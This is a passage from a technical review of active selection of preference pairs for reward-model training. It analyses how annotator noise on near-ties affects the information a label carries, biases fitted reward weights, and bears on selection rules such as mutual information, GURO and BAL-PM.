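Concentrated flips mattered less here than in the fourth case above, perhaps because Uy kept every flip probability below 45%, so even the hardest labels carried some information. A separate model also determined which cases were hard, so the flips did not always fall on the cases that the learner found uncertain. When Uy matched the two conditions so that uncertainty sampling collected the same average share of wrong labels in each, concentrated flips were no more harmful than uniform ones. On one dataset they were less harmful at two of the rates.

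### When the best gap leaves zero

Swapping the two responses changes Δ to −Δ and p to 1 − p, so the information is the same on both sides of a tie. For a smooth curve with a positive slope at zero, expanding the formula for small gaps gives

I(Δ) ≈ 4p′(0)² [1 + (p‴(0)/p′(0) + 4p′(0)²)Δ²],

where p‴ is the third derivative. The first term in the inner brackets describes how the slope changes away from zero. The second is always positive, because answers become less variable as the gap grows. A tie stops being the most informative gap when the sum is positive, that is, when

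p‴(0) > −4p′(0)³.

Under Bradley–Terry the two terms are −½ and ¼. Their sum is negative, so information falls on either side of a tie. A constant flip rate ε leaves the first term unchanged and reduces the second to ¼(1 − 2ε)². The sum stays negative, so a constant flip rate can never move the most informative gap away from zero.

The most informative gap moves away from zero if the curve loses its steepness slowly enough, even when the curve isn't flat at zero. On the borderline curve p = ½ + ½ sin(kΔ), every gap carries the same information, k², until p reaches 1. In the threshold account of noise, a tie is the most informative gap when the threshold is 1 but not once it exceeds about 1.06, so a small change in the threshold can change which pairs a team should label.

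If the flip rate has a sharp peak at a tie, as 0.3e^(−|Δ|) does, the slope rises as soon as the gap moves away from zero. The expansion above doesn't apply to such a curve, but the general formula does. The most informative gap is close to 1, where a label carries Fisher information of 0.192. That is almost five times the 0.040 it carries at a tie, even though 70% of the labels on ties are unflipped.

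### Guessing and slipping in educational tests

Test designers face a similar problem when they choose questions for an examinee. Item response theory, the statistical theory of such tests, gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = c + (d − c)σ(a(t − b)),

where t is the examinee's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The difference t − b corresponds to the reward gap, and the discrimination a corresponds to 1/s. *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis* (2024) describes c as the chance of answering correctly without the necessary knowledge, usually by guessing. The upper limit d allows for inattention, or "slipping", by people who know the answer.

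*An Upper Asymptote for the Three-Parameter Logistic Item-Response Model* (Barton and Lord, 1981) added d to an earlier model that allowed for guessing but not slipping. Adding d improved the fit on two of four datasets and generally left the ability estimates unchanged. Those estimates came from tests that students had already taken, so the result doesn't show whether slipping should affect the choice of questions.

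Without guessing or slipping, the most informative question is one that the examinee has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Guessing shifts the best choice towards easier questions. *Computerized adaptive testing* (2010) sets the chance of a correct guess at 50% for true/false questions, and at that value the most informative question is one that the examinee has an 81% chance of answering correctly. Slipping alone shifts the best choice towards harder questions.

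Magis (2013), in *A note on the item information function of the four-parameter logistic model*, worked out where the information peaks when a question has both guessing and slipping. De Rizzo Meneghetti and Aquino Junior (2017), in *Application and Simulation of Computerized Adaptive Tests Through the Package catsim*, built the formula into software for simulating tests. If guessing and slipping are equally common, their effects on the peak's location cancel, and the peak returns to t = b. Random flips of preference labels fit this case because a flip can turn a win for either response into a loss. Setting c = 0.1 and d = 0.9 gives a peak information of 0.16, the same as for a tie with 10% flips.

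Errors in preference labels can also be unbalanced. Suppose that one time in ten an annotator picks the first response without reading, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model. Then c is 0.1 and d is 1, and the most informative pair is one in which the first response is better by 0.16. This shift is small, so such carelessness hardly weakens the case for selecting near-ties.

Test designers can estimate the discrimination of each question because many examinees answer it, whereas a preference pair usually gets only one label.

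### What a pilot sample must estimate

All these calculations assume that the team knows the noise curve and the approximate gaps. Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues (2006), in *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, call this the design dependence problem. A team can start from a guess, average over a range of plausible values, or update the design as labels arrive, as weighted D-optimal design does.

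A wrong guess about the noise can make a design much less efficient. Atkinson and Woods calculated the loss for logistic regression with one variable, where the slope corresponds to 1/s. If the designer assumes twice the true noise scale, the design is 58% efficient, so it needs about 1.7 times as many measurements as the best design. Assuming half the true scale gives 75% efficiency. Assuming four times the true scale gives 6%, and assuming a quarter of it gives 42%. Overestimating the noise reduces efficiency more because it leads the designer to choose cases so clear that the answers are almost certain.

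A pilot therefore has to include a range of gaps. Khuri and colleagues note that measurements clustered around one point of a curve can't give an accurate estimate of its slope there, so a pilot chosen by uncertainty sampling would give a poor estimate of the noise.

Estimating the flip rate requires clear pairs. If the gaps are known, 50 labels at a gap of 4 give an 84% chance of detecting a 10% flip rate. At a gap of 0.2, detecting it would take almost 20,000 labels, because the flips barely change the preference rate. The same difficulty arises when fitting models to test responses. The Winsteps help page *ASYMPTOTE= item upper and lower asymptotes = No* warns that estimates of c and d, the lower and upper asymptotes, may be poor when there are few data near the ends of the curve.

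Labels at a single large gap aren't enough to distinguish random flips from a larger noise scale. At a gap of 4, a 10% flip rate and a doubled noise scale both leave the better response with about 88% of the votes. At a gap of 1, it gets 68.5% with the flips and 62.2% with the doubled scale. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) estimates the flip rate ε and the scale of the reward together, on comparisons not used to fit the reward. The flip rate must be restricted to values below one half, because reversing the sign of every reward and replacing ε with 1 − ε would fit the labels equally well.

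The pilot can estimate how often labels flip without identifying which ones did. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves that if a label is equally likely beforehand to be flipped or unflipped, the lowest possible error rate in judging which it is, even with the true reward known, is 1/(1 + e^|Δ|). This minimum is 45% at a gap |Δ| of 0.2 and 1.8% at a gap of 4.

The decision about near-ties depends most on how steep the curve is near zero, but the team can't estimate that from labels on exact ties. Distinguishing the flat curve from Bradley–Terry takes about 1,200 labels at a gap of 0.2 and only about 220 at a gap of 1. The team needs to know those gaps from other evidence, such as chains of comparisons. The pilot also needs such chains for both trade-offs and clear pairs, to check whether their noise scales differ by more than a factor of 1.54, which would reverse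 their ranking.

If the estimated curve may still be wrong, Frauen and colleagues suggest mixing some randomly chosen pairs into the selection and giving every pair a minimum chance of being labelled. This is somewhat less efficient if the curve is right, but it keeps supplying labels at gaps the selection rule would otherwise avoid.

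## What noisy near-ties do to the fitted reward

If annotators are less reliable on some pairs than the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the fitted reward gives too little weight to the features on which the responses in those pairs differ. It can then rank responses in the wrong order, and more labels of the same kind only make that order look more certain.

### A weight at half its true size

Suppose the true weights on accuracy and clarity are θ = (1, 1). Annotators judge accuracy with a noise scale of 1, the scale assumed in the model, but clarity is harder to judge and has a noise scale of 2. When two responses differ by 0.4 in clarity alone, annotators prefer the better one with probability σ(0.4/2), or 55.0%. The fitted clarity weight w must satisfy σ(0.4w) = σ(0.4/2), so w = 0.5 and the estimate is (1, 0.5).

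Now take a pair with z = (−0.6, 0.9), whose first response is less accurate but clearer. Its true gap is −0.6 + 0.9 = 0.3. The fitted gap is −0.6 + 0.45 = −0.15, so the fitted reward prefers the wrong response. If the accuracy weight is known exactly, more clarity labels have this effect:

| Labels on clarity pairs | Standard error of the clarity weight | Chance that the fit gets the order wrong |
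|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 85% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | over 99.9% |

The damage comes from the difference between the two noise scales. If both scales were 2, the estimate would be (0.5, 0.5) and the order would be correct. Label flips can do the same harm as a larger noise scale. A 25% flip rate on the clarity pairs halves the slope of the choice curve, which roughly halves the fitted weight.

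Clear pairs limit the bias if annotators judge them with the usual noise. For example, the team could also label pairs that differ by 2 in clarity and have a noise scale of 1.

| Close clarity pairs per clear one | Fitted clarity weight | Fitted gap on the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 9 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 99 | 0.56 | −0.09 |
| No clear pairs | 0.50 | −0.15 |

The order is right as long as the fitted weight exceeds two thirds. A modest share of clear pairs is enough for that, but a rule that selects almost only near-ties includes too few of them.

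### How selection repeats the error

Uncertainty sampling picks the pair with the smallest predicted gap. Suppose one pair differs by 1 in accuracy and another by 1 in clarity. Both have a true gap of 1, but the biased fit predicts 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the clarity pair goes to the annotator. Its label has the same excess noise as the earlier labels, so the fitted weight on clarity stays near 0.5 and the fit underestimates the gap in the next clarity pair too.

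The loop is strongest for differences that annotators can barely detect, such as the hidden falsehoods in Xing's model. The weight on such a feature stays near zero, so every pair that differs only in that feature looks like an exact tie, and uncertainty sampling can use the whole budget on those pairs.

Without excess noise, the loop corrects its early errors. An unlucky run of early answers may push a weight towards zero, but the rule then picks pairs that are informative about that weight, and their labels raise it again. In *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, a 2008 paper on the theory of label selection, Castro and Nowak note that practical methods often do well with a few labels and then fall behind random selection. They take this as a sign that the first few labels often sidetrack the learner.

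Weighted D-optimal design does move on to other pairs, but it overestimates how much information the labels provide. At a predicted gap of 0.5, it calculates an information of 0.235 for each clarity label, while the true value at a noise scale of 2 is 0.059. It therefore moves on from the clarity pairs with only a quarter of the information it has counted. Zhao and Jun's guarantee doesn't help here either, because it assumes that the labels follow the model.

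### What a wrong order costs

Getting the order of a near-tie wrong loses little reward, 0.3 in the example. Castro and Nowak use a standard measure of error that reflects this by weighting each wrong prediction in proportion to |2p − 1|, where p is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response. At a reward gap of 0.3, where 57 annotators in 100 agree with the right order, that factor is 0.15. At a gap of 2 it is 0.76.

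However, a biased weight also affects pairs that are not near-ties, because whether the fitted reward misranks a pair depends on the direction of z, not its length. For example, a pair with z = (−6, 9) has a true gap of 3, so 95% of annotators would prefer the first response if the pair's noise scale were 1. But the fitted gap is −1.5, which ranks the second response higher.

If all directions of z are equally common, the estimate (1, 0.5) misorders 10% of pairs. The reward gaps of these pairs add up to only 2.6% of the total over all pairs, because most of them are small relative to the length of z.

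A language model trained on this reward also loses little. Suppose training can move its responses a fixed distance in feature space, in any direction. Following (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 1) still gains 95% of the available reward. If the clarity weight fell to zero, training would gain only 71%. In this example, moderate excess noise on one feature is therefore tolerable and does much less harm than losing the feature altogether.

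### Early tests with simulated mistakes

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) created *B-Pref*, a benchmark in which simulated teachers compare short recordings of simulated robots. One teacher reverses 10% of its answers however far apart the two rewards are, another follows the Bradley–Terry model, and a third answers "equal" when the rewards are close. The two training methods they tested often did poorly with the first two teachers, which can give wrong labels.

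On a task where a four-legged robot learns to walk, selecting pairs by ensemble disagreement or entropy gave better results than choosing them at random or spreading them over the space of behaviours. With the teacher that reports ties, these rules received more "equal" answers than the others and still earned higher returns. But an "equal" answer contains no random error and is direct evidence that the gap is near zero, so the result doesn't show that near-ties help when an annotator has to choose one of the two.

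*RIME* (2024) reuses four of these teachers, and its tie-reporting teacher answers "equal" when the two rewards differ by less than 10% of the average for a recording of that length. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) uses all six from the original benchmark. On three walking and running tasks, its method did as well with 50 labels as existing methods did with 500. It selected pairs by ensemble disagreement, as the original benchmark did, and the gain came from teaching the reward model how the robot's actions change its state. None of the six teachers randomly flips labels near ties more often than the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

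In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed a random share of the labels in four public preference datasets for language models. They concluded that reward models were largely unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels were wrong. With 30% reversed, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy.

Those percentages understate the loss, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 90% of it would mean 63% accuracy, which loses about a third of the model's lead over guessing. Keeping 79% would lose almost three quarters of that lead.

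Shen and colleagues also found that predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as flips increased, as they should when flips are uniform. Near a tie, a 30% flip rate multiplies the slope of the choice curve by 0.4 for every pair, so all the weights shrink together and the order mostly stays the same. The clarity example is more harmful because only one weight shrinks, which experiments with uniform flips don't test.

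### Flips concentrated on hard cases

Uy's 2026 experiment instead flipped labels on cases near the decision boundary. Its three datasets describe 569 tumours, 1,372 banknotes and 19,020 telescope recordings of gamma rays or background events. On each of 100 random splits, the learner started with 20 correct labels and requested five more at a time until it had 120. Uy scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two classes, over the whole learning curve.

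The chance of a flip rose linearly with a difficulty score that ran from 0 to 1. If the average difficulty were 0.2, an average flip rate of 10% would mean 2% on the easiest cases and 42% on the hardest.

Label flips concentrated near the boundary could hurt uncertainty sampling because the rule collects more wrong labels, or because a wrong label there does more harm than one elsewhere. Uy's comparison isolates the second effect by keeping the average share of wrong labels equal.

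| Dataset | Advantage over random selection, correct labels | Further loss of advantage when flips were concentrated, not uniform | Effect of error location after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | 1.77 points | 0.84 to 1.26 points at six of eight flip rates | No reliable difference |
| Banknotes | 1.45 points | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Telescope | 1.09 points | No reliable difference | Concentrated flips better by 1.38 and 1.89 points at two rates |

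The matching was approximate because it equalised the average share of wrong labels only at the end of the budget, so Uy doesn't claim that location never matters.

Averaged over the learning curve, uncertainty sampling kept its lead even with 30% flips, but it did not always finish ahead. On the tumour data with 30% concentrated flips, it finished 0.24 points behind, with a 95% interval for its lead of −1.33 to 0.91. With correct labels, its lead on the same data peaked at 2.47 points after 35 labels and had fallen to 0.27 points after 400.

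The effect of uncertainty sampling also depended on the measure. On the telescope data with 120 correct labels, it raised balanced accuracy by 1.12 points but lowered average precision by 2.21 points. Average precision measures how well a model's scores rank the cases, so it is closer to the purpose of reward models, which developers use to rank responses.

These results apply only partly to preference pairs. Logistic regression is the right kind of model, and uncertainty sampling works the same way in both settings. But in Uy's test, the chance of a flip depended on a case's distance from a boundary, not on which feature it involved. Such flips tend to weaken all the weights by similar factors, which leaves the boundary roughly in place. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about noise that falls mainly on one feature, as in the clarity example.

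Two other differences made the test easier than preference labelling. Every tumour has a correct label, whereas annotators would split almost evenly on a near-tie even without any flips. The learner also began with 20 labels guaranteed to be right, which protects it from a bad start. A team collecting human preferences would have to pay for such a set.

### Unstable preferences

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people who choose between two cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney. Each simulated person had a weight for every patient feature and answered 5 to 50 comparisons. The researchers compared random selection with two active rules. One, similar to uncertainty sampling, picks the comparison closest to the current decision boundary. The other, a Bayesian rule, picks the comparison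 expected to most reduce uncertainty about the person's preferences (the one with the greatest mutual information).

Response noise, one of the two kinds tested, is a random error added to the difference in value between the two cases, so mistakes occur mostly on near-ties. The Bayesian rule beat random selection even at high levels of this noise, and at a noise level of 2 it moved ahead after as few as 20 comparisons. The boundary rule did better than random selection at low noise and about the same at high noise.

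With preference noise, the person's weights vary randomly around a fixed average from one question to the next. Both active rules then did about as well as random selection at almost every noise level above zero.

Part of the contrast may come from the amount of noise. When the weights vary, the error in the gap is proportional to the length of z. If each feature takes the values 1 to 10 equally often, the standard deviation of this error is about four times that of response noise with the same setting. The rest of the contrast may come from the form of the noise. Preference noise is a case of the distance-dependent scale described earlier, so a longer z brings no extra information, and a rule that seeks out long trade-offs gains nothing from them.

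In a third set of simulations, the weights changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. With five features, the Bayesian rule recovered and overtook random selection within about 20 comparisons, even when the new weights were unrelated to the old ones. With ten features and a late change, both active rules, which had chosen their questions using answers that no longer applied, did as badly as random selection or worse.

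Both kinds of noise have some basis in real behaviour. Keswani and colleagues cite a kidney allocation study by Boestler and colleagues in which participants answered 60 comparisons a day for ten days. On some repeated comparisons, participants departed from their usual answer 10% to 18% of the time, and the results suggest more variation on comparisons they found difficult. Many participants' fitted weights also differed considerably from day to day. Annotators who label chatbot responses for weeks might drift in the same way, although the study didn't test that.

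### A test on crowd labels

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, used labels from real people to compare active and random selection. Their method, PreferenceEKF, estimates a small neural network's weights and the uncertainty in them, and updates both after each label. They tested it and four other methods, all using the mutual information rule, on 12 simulated control tasks with a budget of 60 labels.

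In the main experiments, the labels came from a simulated annotator with an error rate of 5% to 15%. Active selection clearly helped three of the methods. An ensemble of five networks gained the most, 0.12 on a normalised score for how well the model predicted held-out labels over the whole run. PreferenceEKF gained 0.01, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), and a method based on dropout did slightly worse with active selection.

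Zhou and Biyik then repeated the comparison with crowdsourced human labels. No method predicted these labels well, and active selection did not beat random selection for any of them. The ensemble's result is more informative than PreferenceEKF's, because active selection had given PreferenceEKF almost no advantage in the earlier comparison.

They suggest that the crowd contained people with different preferences, which a single reward can't represent. Excess noise on near-ties would also fit the result, as would annotators judging the recordings by something other than the reward the task designers intended. The test can't distinguish these explanations because each would weaken the link between the features and the labels.

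PreferenceEKF also handles near-ties in a way that could amplify noise. Its updates are largest when the predicted gap is zero, and it assumes every answer has a variance of 0.07. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the variance at a tie is 0.25, so the method treats these answers as more than three times as precise as they are. This can't fully explain why PreferenceEKF failed on the crowd labels, because the other four methods failed on them too.

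The choice of selection rule mattered even with simulated labels. When Zhou and Biyik replaced mutual information with entropy or ensemble disagreement, active selection no longer helped the two best methods. Their score may also count against near-ties, because it penalises predicted probabilities that are too high or too low, and near-ties provide little information about the overall size of θ. Active selection might have done better on a test that scored only the order of each pair.

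### How a flat choice curve slows active learning

Castro and Nowak worked out how much any selection rule can gain when labels are noisy near the boundary. In their simplest case, the learner looks for a point on a line at which the more likely label changes. Applied to preferences, position on the line corresponds to the reward gap and the boundary to a tie. Their key assumption is that near the boundary

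|p − ½| grows in proportion to |Δ|^(κ−1).

κ describes how flat the choice curve is near a tie. If κ = 1, the choice probability jumps at the tie, and active learning works almost as well as it does without noise. If κ = 2, the curve crosses one half in a straight line, as the Bradley–Terry curve does. If κ is above 2, the curve is flat at the tie.

With n labels, the error of the best active learner shrinks as n^(−κ/(2κ−2)). The error of the best passive learner, which spreads its labels evenly, shrinks more slowly, as n^(−κ/(2κ−1)). Each mistake adds to the error in proportion to |2p − 1|. The table shows how many times as many labels are needed to cut the error to a hundredth of its original value.

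| Curve near a tie | κ | Active | Passive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, as in Bradley–Terry | 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| p − ½ grows as Δ² | 3 | 460 | 2,200 | 4.6 |
| p − ½ grows as Δ³ | 4 | 1,000 | 3,200 | 3.2 |
| Limit of a completely flat curve | ∞ | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

Most of the noise models considered earlier leave κ at 2. A constant flip rate below one half, or one that peaks at 30% at a tie, makes the curve less steep there but not flat. This noise makes every label less useful but doesn't change the rates in the table. The flat curve, with a flip rate of 50% at a tie, has κ = 3, which reduces the advantage of active learning but doesn't remove it.

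Kpotufe, Yuan and Zhao (2021), in *Nuances in Margin Conditions Determine Gains in Active Learning*, found a less favourable result under another common condition, which allows whole regions of exact ties. If the inputs are also spread almost evenly, no active learner improves on the passive rate. For preferences, a region of exact ties might contain all the pairs that differ only in a feature nobody cares about.

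The ratios apply to learners that assume nothing about the choice curve beyond its flatness. If the reward is linear and the curve is correctly specified, the error of an ordinary logistic regression on random pairs already shrinks as 1/n. Selection can then improve on this only by a constant factor, which may be large. If the assumed curve is wrong, the error may stop shrinking, as in the clarity example.

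### Why some near-ties are necessary

Choices near indifference can also be essential, as Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*. They consider someone who makes a series of yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, such as an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat patients for heart attacks. The doctor treats a patient if the probability of a heart attack is at least c. This threshold expresses the doctor's preferences because it depends on how the doctor weighs needless treatment against a missed heart attack.

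An observer who knows the probabilities can find c by looking for the point at which the decisions switch. To estimate it to within ε, with a chance of failure of at most δ, it is enough to observe

log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c is the density of cases near the threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c = 1, and 74 decisions locate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can do better than this by more than a constant factor.

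If every patient either certainly has a heart attack or certainly doesn't, the observer learns nothing about c from any number of decisions, because any doctor would treat the first group and not the second.

The result also covers some systematic mistakes, such as a doctor ignoring part of the evidence. If the observer doesn't know which part, the number of decisions they need can grow as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

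However, the doctor in this model never makes a random error and switches exactly at c, so decisions close to the threshold are as reliable as any other. An observer who could choose the cases would start at a probability of 50% and halve the remaining range each time, locating c to within 0.05 after four decisions. But human preference labels are least reliable close to the threshold.

Random errors also make clear pairs more informative than they are in this model. If 88% of annotators prefer the more accurate response and 88% prefer the clearer one, a Bradley–Terry fit can give a reward gap of 2 in both cases, which allows the two weights to be compared without any near-ties. The comparison is valid only if both kinds of pair have the same noise scale.

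Using a trade-off pair avoids this assumption. For the pair with z = (−0.6, 0.9), the true gap is 0.3, and more than half of annotators prefer the better response at any noise scale. Extra noise only increases the number of labels a majority vote needs to be right 95% of the time, from about 120 at a scale of 1 to about 480 at a scale of 2.

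## Selection rules that model unreliable answers

Extra votes can settle the order of a noisy near-tie, but a team has to decide whether those votes are worth paying for. Several selection rules use a model of how people answer to estimate how informative a label would be. These rules make different assumptions about annotator noise, so they differ in how strongly they favour near-ties.

### Mutual information

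The mutual information between a label and the reward parameters θ is the expected fall in uncertainty about θ from seeing the label. It is symmetric, so a program can calculate it from predicted answers alone:

mutual information = H(p̄) − average of H(p_θ).

Here p_θ is the preference probability under one plausible value of θ, p̄ is the average of p_θ over all plausible values, and H is the entropy of a two-way answer in bits. H(p̄) measures how hard the answer is to predict now. The average of H(p_θ) measures how hard it would still be to predict if the team knew θ. The difference is the uncertainty that a label can help remove.

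Take two pairs for which the model predicts a 50/50 split.

| Pair | Predictions under plausible θ | Entropy of the predicted answer | Expected entropy if θ were known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed tie | All say 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Disputed pair | Half say 90%, half say 10% | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Uncertainty sampling gives both pairs the same score. But a label on the agreed tie is equally likely to go either way under every plausible θ, so it gives no information about θ. A label on the disputed pair favours one group of θ values over the other by nine to one. The disputed pair has a true reward gap of about 2.2, so it isn't a near-tie, but the plausible θ values differ on the direction of the gap.

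For the three running examples, suppose again that plausible values of θ have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The mutual information is then 0.007 bits for the near-duplicate, 0.134 for the trade-off and 0.078 for the clear pair. Weighted D-optimal design ranks the three pairs in the same order. Once θ is fairly well known, mutual information is about half the D-optimal gain in the same units, so the two rules mostly agree.

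### When the assumed noise is too low

The subtraction removes only the noise that the answer model includes. Suppose annotators flip 25% of their labels on the disputed pair and the model omits these flips. The true preference rates are then 70% and 30% instead of 90% and 10%, and a label carries 0.12 bits instead of 0.53. A label on another pair, with predictions of 80% and 20% and no flips, would carry 0.28 bits. The rule still picks the disputed pair, although a label on the other pair carries more than twice as much information.

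The same mistake distorts how the model updates on the answer. After three matching answers on the disputed pair, the model assigns 99.9% probability to one group of θ values, but the evidence supports only 93%.

Underestimating the noise on trade-offs causes a similar error. If the noise scale for trade-offs is 2 instead of 1, the trade-off's mutual information falls from 0.134 to 0.041 bits, below the clear pair's 0.078, but a rule that assumes a scale of 1 still chooses the trade-off. Selecting by mutual information therefore protects against noisy near-ties only to the extent that the model describes them accurately.

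### Easy questions in robotics

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, used mutual information to make a robot's questions easier to answer. The robot shows a person two possible motions and asks which is better. Volume removal, an established rule, picks the question whose answer should eliminate the most candidate values of θ. For two options its score is 2p̄(1 − p̄), so it ranks questions exactly as uncertainty sampling does. If a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible, it may ask the person to compare 4.9 with 5.1. Bıyık and colleagues prove that the best question under volume removal shows the same motion twice, a question that mutual information scores at zero.

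In tests on four simulated tasks, with 100 random reward functions and a pool of 500,000 questions, selecting questions by mutual information led to faster learning than volume removal on every task. The simulated users also gave fewer wrong answers than with volume removal, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than with random questions. The questions are therefore "easy" mainly in comparison with those selected by volume removal.

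The user study had 15 participants for two simulated tasks, driving a car and tossing an object, and 12 for a real robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each rule.

| Measure | Result for mutual information against volume removal |
|---|---|
| Ease of choosing, on a seven-point scale | Easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005) |
| Options that participants couldn't tell apart | Fewer in driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005) |
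| Final motion, optimised for the learned reward | Preferred in driving and tossing (p < 0.05) |

This is direct evidence from people that the questions were easier and the learned rewards better. But the study had no random questions for comparison, and participants first ranked the features by importance, which was meant to make their answers more consistent.

In the simulations, users could also answer "about equal". The model adds a smallest noticeable difference, δ, to the Bradley–Terry formula. With δ = 1, users choose "about equal" 46% of the time when the gap is zero and 22% of the time when it is 2. This option reduced wrong answers and sped up learning for both rules. Throwing away the "about equal" answers slowed learning on three of the four tasks, so part of the benefit came from those answers themselves.

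Bıyık and colleagues also derive a stopping rule, which subtracts each question's cost from its mutual information and ends the questioning when no difference is positive. With a pool that contains only agreed ties, this rule would end the questioning immediately, whereas uncertainty sampling would keep requesting labels.

They acknowledge that how well their approach works depends on how well it models human answers. One remedy is to treat δ or the noise scale as another unknown and average over its plausible values. When they did this for δ, questions with the "about equal" option still worked better than forced choices, though not as well as when δ was known. Laidlaw and Russell reply that choices near indifference can be essential, but their argument concerns people who make no random errors.

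### A constant error rate

*Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) presents AMPLe, a method that allows for wrong answers while learning the weights one user gives to attributes such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Each candidate set of weights predicts a definite winner for every pair. After each answer, AMPLe multiplies a candidate's probability by 1 − γ if it predicted the answer and by γ if it didn't. A single wrong answer therefore can't rule out the true weights.

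AMPLe picks the pair whose predicted answer is closest to 50/50, as uncertainty sampling does. Under AMPLe's noise model, this is the same as maximising mutual information. The error rate γ is the same on every pair, so the entropy that would remain if the weights were known is also the same, and subtracting it doesn't change the ranking.

AMPLe's weakness is that it gives an answer on a near-tie as much weight as one on a clear pair. With γ = 0.1, it treats every label as 90% reliable, while the Bradley–Terry model gives 55% at a gap of 0.2. Oh and colleagues prove that the estimate still converges to the true weights, and that an ordinary logistic update is not guaranteed to. This guarantee helps little when the budget is small, because early, nearly random answers on near-ties move the estimate as far as reliable answers do.

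### Batches of comparisons for language models

A robot can update its model after each answer, but teams that label language model responses usually send out hundreds of pairs at once. The 320 pairs with the highest mutual information may all address the same uncertainty in the model, which would make most of their labels redundant.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) address this with BAL-PM, a method introduced in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. BAL-PM trains several small networks on features from a frozen language model and uses their disagreement to compute mutual information. It adds a bonus to this value for prompts from thinly covered regions of the feature space, and updates the bonus after adding each pair to the batch.

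In tests, BAL-PM selected from a pool of about 92,000 pairs of Reddit post summaries with recorded human judgements. It needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict held-out Reddit preferences equally well, and 68% fewer for summaries of news articles, which were not in the pool. The saving on Reddit was about the same with much larger language models. Selecting by mutual information without the bonus did no better than random selection on Reddit, and about 30% of the prompts in each batch were repeats.

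A variant that kept the bonus but replaced mutual information with the total entropy of the predicted answer did much worse. Melo and colleagues attribute this to the high level of noise in preference labels. This result is the most relevant to near-ties, and it supports subtracting the expected noise from the total entropy, even when the noise model is plain Bradley–Terry.

BAL-PM still relies on that model, and its bonus depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't distinguish a near-duplicate from a trade-off. Its score also measures predicted probabilities as well as the order of each pair. In Zhou and Biyik's later test on crowd labels, mutual information gave no advantage over random selection, so the same savings may not occur elsewhere.

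### A rule for putting items in order

Discounting noisy answers can go too far if the aim is a complete ranking. Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues (2024), in *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample*, separate the randomness in people's answers from uncertainty about the model, but want a pair with plenty of both. Their rule, GURO, picks the pair with the largest value of

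p(1 − p) √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

This is approximately the standard error of the predicted preference probability, because p(1 − p) converts an error in the estimated gap into an error in the probability. An agreed tie scores zero because its predicted probability is 50% with no uncertainty.

Squaring the GURO score gives the variance of the predicted probability. Dividing that by p(1 − p), the variance of an answer, gives p(1 − p)zᵀH⁻¹z, the quantity that weighted D-optimal design maximises. D-optimal design therefore lowers a pair's score when its answers are noisy, which GURO doesn't do. To score as high as the near-tie, the clear pair needs a z 2.36 times as long under GURO, but only 1.54 times as long under D-optimal design.

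GURO leaves out the penalty because some pairs need several noisy labels before their order is clear. One test used simulated Bradley–Terry answers to order 200 chest X-rays by the patient's apparent age. Selection by mutual information at first improved the ordering about as fast as GURO, then stalled at a higher error. Bergström and colleagues think it stalled because it avoided the pairs on which annotators disagree. A wrong noise model can't be the cause, because the simulated answers followed the model exactly.

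The experiments also used recorded human answers to three questions: which of two people looks older, which of two images is more distorted, and which of two political advertisements is more negative. The face dataset is the largest, with 110,349 comparisons of 6,072 images. GURO did at least as well as every baseline on all three datasets. With a purely feature-based model, selection by mutual information levelled off at a higher error than random selection.

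Another possible explanation for that last result is the features, which were good enough for a rough order but not a fine one. A model with poor features may treat its own errors as noise in the answers, and selection by mutual information would then avoid the pairs the model gets wrong. The disadvantage shrank when the researchers gave each item its own adjustable score in addition to its features, which fits this explanation.

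### Choosing the annotator as well as the pair

Noise also depends on who answers. In *Dual Active Learning*, Liu and colleagues give each annotator a separate reliability β for each topic, where β is the inverse of the noise scale. Their full method chooses the pair and annotator together, by maximising

β² p(1 − p) zᵀH⁻¹z, with p = σ(βΔ).

They prove that the most reliable annotator isn't always the most informative. The value of β²p(1 − p) shows why.

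| Reward gap Δ | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.062 | 0.248 | 0.961 |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.105 | 0.071 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.018 | 0.001 |

Doubling an annotator's reliability makes their label on a near-tie about four times as informative. But on a very clear pair, a reliable annotator's answer is too predictable to reveal the size of the gap, Δ. The most informative reliability is about 2.4/Δ, so near-ties should go to the most reliable annotators and clear pairs to less reliable ones.

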